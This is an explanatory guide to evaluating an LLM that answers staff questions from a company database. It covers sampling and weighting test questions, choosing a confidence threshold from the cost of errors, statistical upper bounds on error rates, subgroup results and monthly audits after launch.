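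IMDA also advises organisations to set their pass marks before testing, so that nobody can move them after seeing the results. The team writes down that the system must pass all 40 questions and that the benefit of its right answers must outweigh the harm of its wrong ones.

### Drawing 1,200 questions from the log

The log holds the 40,000 questions that staff emailed to the analysts over the past year. The team needs the whole year because questions about tax and stocktaking come mainly in certain months. It sorts the questions by subject and risk, then draws a random sample from each group:

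| Type of question | Share of the log | Questions in the test set | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock and deliveries | 60% | 480 | 1.5 |
| Sales and profit margins | 30% | 360 | 1 |
| Payments and credit limits | 5% | 180 | 0.33 |
| Not answerable from the database | 5% | 180 | 0.33 |

A proportional sample of the log would include only 60 questions about payments and credit, too few to measure errors on the riskiest subject. The team draws 180 instead and corrects for this with weights. Each subject's weight is the number of questions it would have in a proportional sample, divided by the number the team drew. The 40 special questions stay outside the 1,200 because nobody knows how often such situations will arise.

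IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 questions for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Tests of this size can reveal common faults but cannot show that errors are rare. If a system makes no mistakes on 50 questions, its true error rate could still be as high as 5.8%, or 1.5% if it makes none on 200.

IMDA suggests generating more questions from a small set of examples when real ones are scarce. Ten rewordings of one question test whether the system handles different phrasing, but they aren't independent, so the team counts them as one question and keeps them together when it splits the test set.

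The log also contains vague questions, such as "How did the Leeds branch do last month?" The team keeps them and has people grade the answers. The International Network warns that automatic grading can lead evaluators to test whatever a machine can score instead of what they want to know.

Two analysts then independently work out a reference answer to each question, or agree that the database has none. At 15 minutes per analyst, this takes 600 hours, which is probably the largest expense of the project. They settle disagreements with the department that owns the data, and they save a copy of the database as it stood that day. Even if only 1% of the reference answers were still wrong, they would affect two or three of every 240 answers.

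### Choosing a threshold from the costs

The team divides each type of question at random into two equal parts. This gives a calibration half of 600 questions, for choosing the threshold, and a test half of 600, which nobody looks at yet. Here are the results on the calibration half. A right answer earns 1 point and a declined question earns 0:

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Score if an error costs 19 | Score if an error costs 4 |
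|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 480 | 48 | −480 | 240 |
| 0.7 | 390 | 23 | −70 | 275 |
| 0.9 | 240 | 5 | 140 | 215 |

At a threshold of 0.9, the system gives 235 right answers and 5 wrong ones. Each wrong answer carries a penalty of 19, so the score is 235 − 5 × 19, or 140. This is the best threshold for the wholesaler. If staff checked every figure against an invoice, the penalty would fall to 4 and the best threshold would be 0.7.

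The reason becomes clearer when the answers are grouped by confidence score:

| Confidence score | Right | Wrong | Share right | Points if an error costs 19 | Points if an error costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or higher | 235 | 5 | 97.9% | 140 | 215 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 132 | 18 | 88.0% | −210 | 60 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 65 | 25 | 72.2% | −410 | −35 |

An answer is worth giving if its probability of being right exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*), where *L* is the penalty for an error. This threshold is 95% when the penalty is 19 and 80% when it is 4. Only answers with scores of 0.9 or higher pass the 95% threshold, but all those with scores of 0.7 or higher pass the 80% threshold.

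The 95% is a probability, while 0.9 is just a score, so the team cannot simply set the threshold at 0.95.

A rough estimate of the penalty for a wrong answer is enough to choose a threshold here. If each right answer counts as 1, the answers scoring from 0.7 to 0.9 (132 right and 18 wrong) are worth giving only if the penalty is below 132/18, or about 7.3. The answers in the top group (235 right and 5 wrong) are worth giving unless the penalty is above 235/5, or 47. The threshold of 0.9 is therefore the best of the three for any penalty between 7.3 and 47.

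A company comparing several confidence scores may come across a summary called the area under the risk-coverage curve, where a lower figure is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes training models to lower it. To calculate it, an evaluator ranks the answers from most to least confident, finds the selective risk of the top answer, the top two, the top three and so on, and averages the results. Suppose five answers, in order of confidence, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The selective risks are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, so the average is about 0.20.

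This measure weights confident errors heavily. With five answers, an error in the most confident answer adds about 11 times as much to the total as an error in the least confident. But the average includes coverage levels the wholesaler would never use, so a score with a better average could still do worse at 40% coverage. Once a company knows what its errors cost, the cost table is a better guide.

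### How certain the error rate is

Five wrong answers out of 240 is 2.1%, but another 240 questions might have produced two errors or nine. The team therefore calculates an upper bound, *u*, which is the error rate at which five or fewer errors would occur only 5% of the time:

Σ C(240, *k*) *u*^*k* (1 − *u*)^(240 − *k*) = 0.05, summed over *k* from 0 to 5

The solution, 4.3%, is the one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson bound. If the true rate were higher, so few errors would have been unlikely. Salem and colleagues used the same kind of bound to set thresholds for groups of questions.

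With a penalty of 19 for each wrong answer, the system breaks even when 5% of its answers are wrong. The 4.3% upper bound on its error rate is below that, but it doesn't account for the team having tried three thresholds. If the team divides the bound's allowed 5% chance of failure by three to correct for this, as Dong and Shinnou do, the bound rises to 5.1%, just above the break-even point.

Very low error rates take a lot of evidence. Suppose the company wanted to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of the answers were wrong. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the probability of *n* right answers in a row would be 0.99^*n*, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 299. The system would have to answer 299 questions without a single error:

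| Wrong answers found | Answers needed to show an error rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

Declined questions don't count towards these totals, so a system that answers 40% of its questions would need about 750 labelled questions to produce 299 answers.

Asking the same questions several times does not solve the problem. Five runs of 240 questions produce 1,200 answers, but the system may get the same question wrong in all five. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from NIST, warns that some common calculations give invalid estimates of uncertainty. It distinguishes accuracy on the test questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which is what a company needs to know. NIST recommends a type of statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question separately from the variation between runs, and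 tried it on 22 leading language models and three public benchmarks. The wholesaler can avoid most of this complication by counting one answer per question.

### Reporting the result on the untouched half

Another reason the 2.1% error rate is probably too low is that the team chose 0.9 because it saw few errors there. If 13 of the 240 answers had been wrong, the score would have been −20, and the team would have rejected the threshold. A threshold is more likely to be chosen when the model happens to do well on the calibration questions, and that luck does not carry over to new questions. The bias grows with the number of thresholds, prompts and confidence scores that the team tries.

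The test half had no influence on the choice, so it gives a fair estimate. The team runs the system on it once, with the threshold fixed at 0.9:

| Type of question | Answered | Wrong | Score if an error costs 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock and deliveries | 124 | 2 | 84 |
| Sales and profit margins | 81 | 2 | 41 |
| Payments and credit limits | 40 | 3 | −20 |
| Not answerable from the database | 1 | 1 | −19 |
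| All | 246 | 8 | 86 |

The team should report an error rate of 8/246, or 3.3%, with an upper bound of 5.8%. The system has met the pass mark because its score is positive, but the upper bound is above the 5% break-even point. The evidence favours a launch but is inconclusive, so the company should check the live answers closely at first.

The 3.3% error rate also comes from a test set with a larger share of risky questions than staff normally ask. Weighting each row to correct for this gives 6.3 errors in 281 answers, so staff would see an error rate of about 2.3%. The weighted coverage is 47%. The report should give both error rates, since the lower one describes a typical day and the higher one better reflects performance on difficult subjects.

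If the team now adjusts the prompt to fix the eight errors, the test half becomes calibration data, and the team needs new questions for the next report. The team should also keep the test questions private, as with code tests, and out of the examples in the system's prompt.

### Question types and regions

Three of the eight errors were among the 40 answers about payments and credit limits, an error rate of 7.5%. IMDA recommends breaking results down this way, and points out that a system with 99% accuracy may still fail dangerously in the remaining 1%. Forty answers are too few to be sure that the system does worse on payments than on other subjects. But the score for payments is negative and the mistakes are expensive, so the company sends all payment questions to the analysts until it has more evidence.

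Accuracy can also vary by region. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) had language models sort reports of political violence and protest into six categories, using 1,000 events each from Nigeria and Cameroon. The reference answers came from ACLED, a database of armed conflict.

| Model | Accuracy, Nigeria | Accuracy, Cameroon |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 79.3% | 69.9% |
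| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.5% | 68.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 76.0% | 66.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.4% | 61.8% |
| AfroConfliBERT | 97.2% | 94.3% |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 97.0% | 96.4% |

All six models did worse on Cameroon. The gap was about 4 to 10 percentage points for the four general models and no more than 3 for the other two, which the researchers trained on 81,104 African events from the same database. These are small models used for a different task from the wholesaler's, but the comparison shows that an average over two countries can hide a large difference.

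Gemma classified 18.3% of the battles in Cameroon and 11.3% of those in Nigeria as violence against civilians, but never made the opposite mistake. An organisation relying on it would overcount attacks on civilians, especially in Cameroon. Muki and Owolabi recommend matching the amount of human oversight to the difficulty of each region.

The wholesaler has a similar risk in its northern branches, which it bought from a competitor and still use the old product codes. Separate thresholds for the two regions would guard against this, but each region would then need enough data. To show that a group's error rate is below 5%, the team needs at least 59 answers without an error. Salem and colleagues did not set a separate threshold for any group with fewer than 30 calibration questions. The wholesaler can do the same for its small groups and either merge them with similar ones or send their questions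 to people.

### How much work the analysts can take

With payment questions excluded, the system would answer about 45% of what staff ask. If it receives 200 questions a day, about 111 go to the analysts. At 20 minutes each, that is 37 hours of work, more than five people can do in a seven-hour day. The analysts answered all 200 before the launch, so the system would save them a lot of time, but the company couldn't move most of the analysts to other jobs.

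The company can include the delay in the score, as a hospital can. Suppose each declined question subtracts *d* points. On the calibration half, the system declines 360 questions at a threshold of 0.9 and 210 at 0.7. The scores are then 140 − 360*d* and −70 − 210*d*, which are equal when *d* is 1.4. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 would make sense only if the average penalty for a delay were more than 1.4 times the credit for a right answer.

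Separate thresholds would work better. If warehouse staff can see at a glance that a stock figure is wrong, the company could use 0.7 for stock questions and keep 0.9 for sales, after testing the combination on fresh questions.

The company could also have an analyst approve every answer before showing it, but this review becomes unreliable at large volumes. IMDA warns that reviewers may tire or start to trust the system too much. An analyst who has approved 50 correct queries in a row may not read the next one carefully.

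### Auditing the answers that staff see

After the launch, the company no longer has a reference answer for each question, which is a common problem. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review of 87 papers and on comments from about 200 outside experts and staff of more than ten US federal agencies at three NIST workshops. Missing reference data was one of the main obstacles, along with the difficulty of detecting gradual changes and the cost of human review. Participants also wanted agreed limits that would trigger action when performance fell. The study records what practitioners find difficult, but not how many companies audit their systems or how they do it.

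*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a 2025 review of research and practitioners' writing, found that model performance and changes in data receive far more attention than responsible use. It also found few automated monitoring tools that companies can adapt to their needs, so the wholesaler will probably have to design its own checks.

Complaints are a poor substitute for an audit because staff complain only about mistakes they notice. A participant in one of the NIST workshops also expected people to ignore automatic surveys unless they were unhappy.

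The wholesaler therefore has analysts check a random sample of 300 displayed answers each month. For each answer, an analyst writes a query without seeing the system's query and runs it on a saved copy of the data from the time of the question. The system must record the question, its query, the result, the confidence score, and the model and prompt versions so that analysts can reconstruct what happened. The sample comes from the answers that staff received, so it needs no weights.

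The company decides in advance what it will do with the results:

| Wrong answers out of 300 | What the company does |
|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | Continues, because the upper bound is below the 5% break-even point |
| 9 to 15 | Audits another 300 answers |
| 16 or more | Stops showing answers until it finds the cause and resets the threshold |

Suppose the first audit finds 7 errors in 300 answers. The error rate is 2.3% and the upper bound is 4.3%, so the company now has the evidence that the test half could not provide. Checking 300 answers takes about 75 hours. After several good months, the company can reduce the sample, though it will then take longer to notice a decline.

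The analysts already answer the questions the system declines, so the company can compare their answers with the ones the system withheld. These comparisons take almost no extra work and show whether the threshold has become too strict. They cannot replace the audit, because they include no answers with high confidence scores.

The company can also track figures that don't require checking any answers, such as the share of questions with a score above 0.9. If that share jumps from 47% to 60% in a week, something has changed. But accuracy can fall while the scores stay steady. If the finance department starts recording sales in euros instead of pounds, the model may write the same queries with the same confidence, and every total will be wrong.

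### Resetting the threshold after a change

A threshold belongs to one combination of model, prompt and database. IMDA recommends different tests for different occasions:

| Occasion | What to test |
|---|---|
| Scheduled review | A small selection of the original questions |
| Feedback from users on a subject that the tests missed | The original questions, with new ones on that subject |
| New model, prompt, feature or system design | All the original questions again |

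A small selection of questions can show that something has broken, but not that accuracy is slowly falling. The wholesaler's system would answer about 45 of 100 questions. If its error rate rose from 2% to 5%, the expected number of errors would rise from about one to about two, which nobody would notice. The monthly audit is better suited to detecting this kind of decline. Rao and colleagues report that experts have not agreed on how often to re-evaluate a system, or on whether to do so on a schedule or after particular events.

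After a larger change, it is not enough to check that the new version is more accurate. Suppose that the wholesaler switches to a better model that is also more confident, and runs it on the calibration half:

| Model and threshold | Answered | Wrong | Score if an error costs 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, 0.9 | 240 | 5 | 140 |
| New model, 0.9 | 410 | 29 | −170 |
| New model, 0.97 | 300 | 6 | 180 |

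The better model would do more harm than good at the old threshold, but at 0.97 it gives more right answers than the old model with almost the same error rate. The 180 points are a calibration result, so the team again needs test questions it didn't use to choose the threshold. It can take them from recent logs, which also keeps the test set close to what staff now ask.

Even a harmless-looking change to the prompt can have a similar effect. Salem and colleagues found that they could restore their error limits by recalibrating on examples that used the new prompt. IMDA adds that an instruction meant to fix one kind of failure may cause another, so the team repeats the whole test, not just the questions that went wrong. The provider of a hosted model may also replace it without much notice, so the company should stay on one version where it can and rerun the calibration questions whenever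 the version changes.

A change to the database affects the reference answers as well as the system. When the wholesaler splits its customer table into two, some reference queries stop working and others still run but return different results. The analysts have to repair these queries before running the test. Otherwise the test will count right answers as wrong, and the team may raise the threshold in response to errors the system never made.
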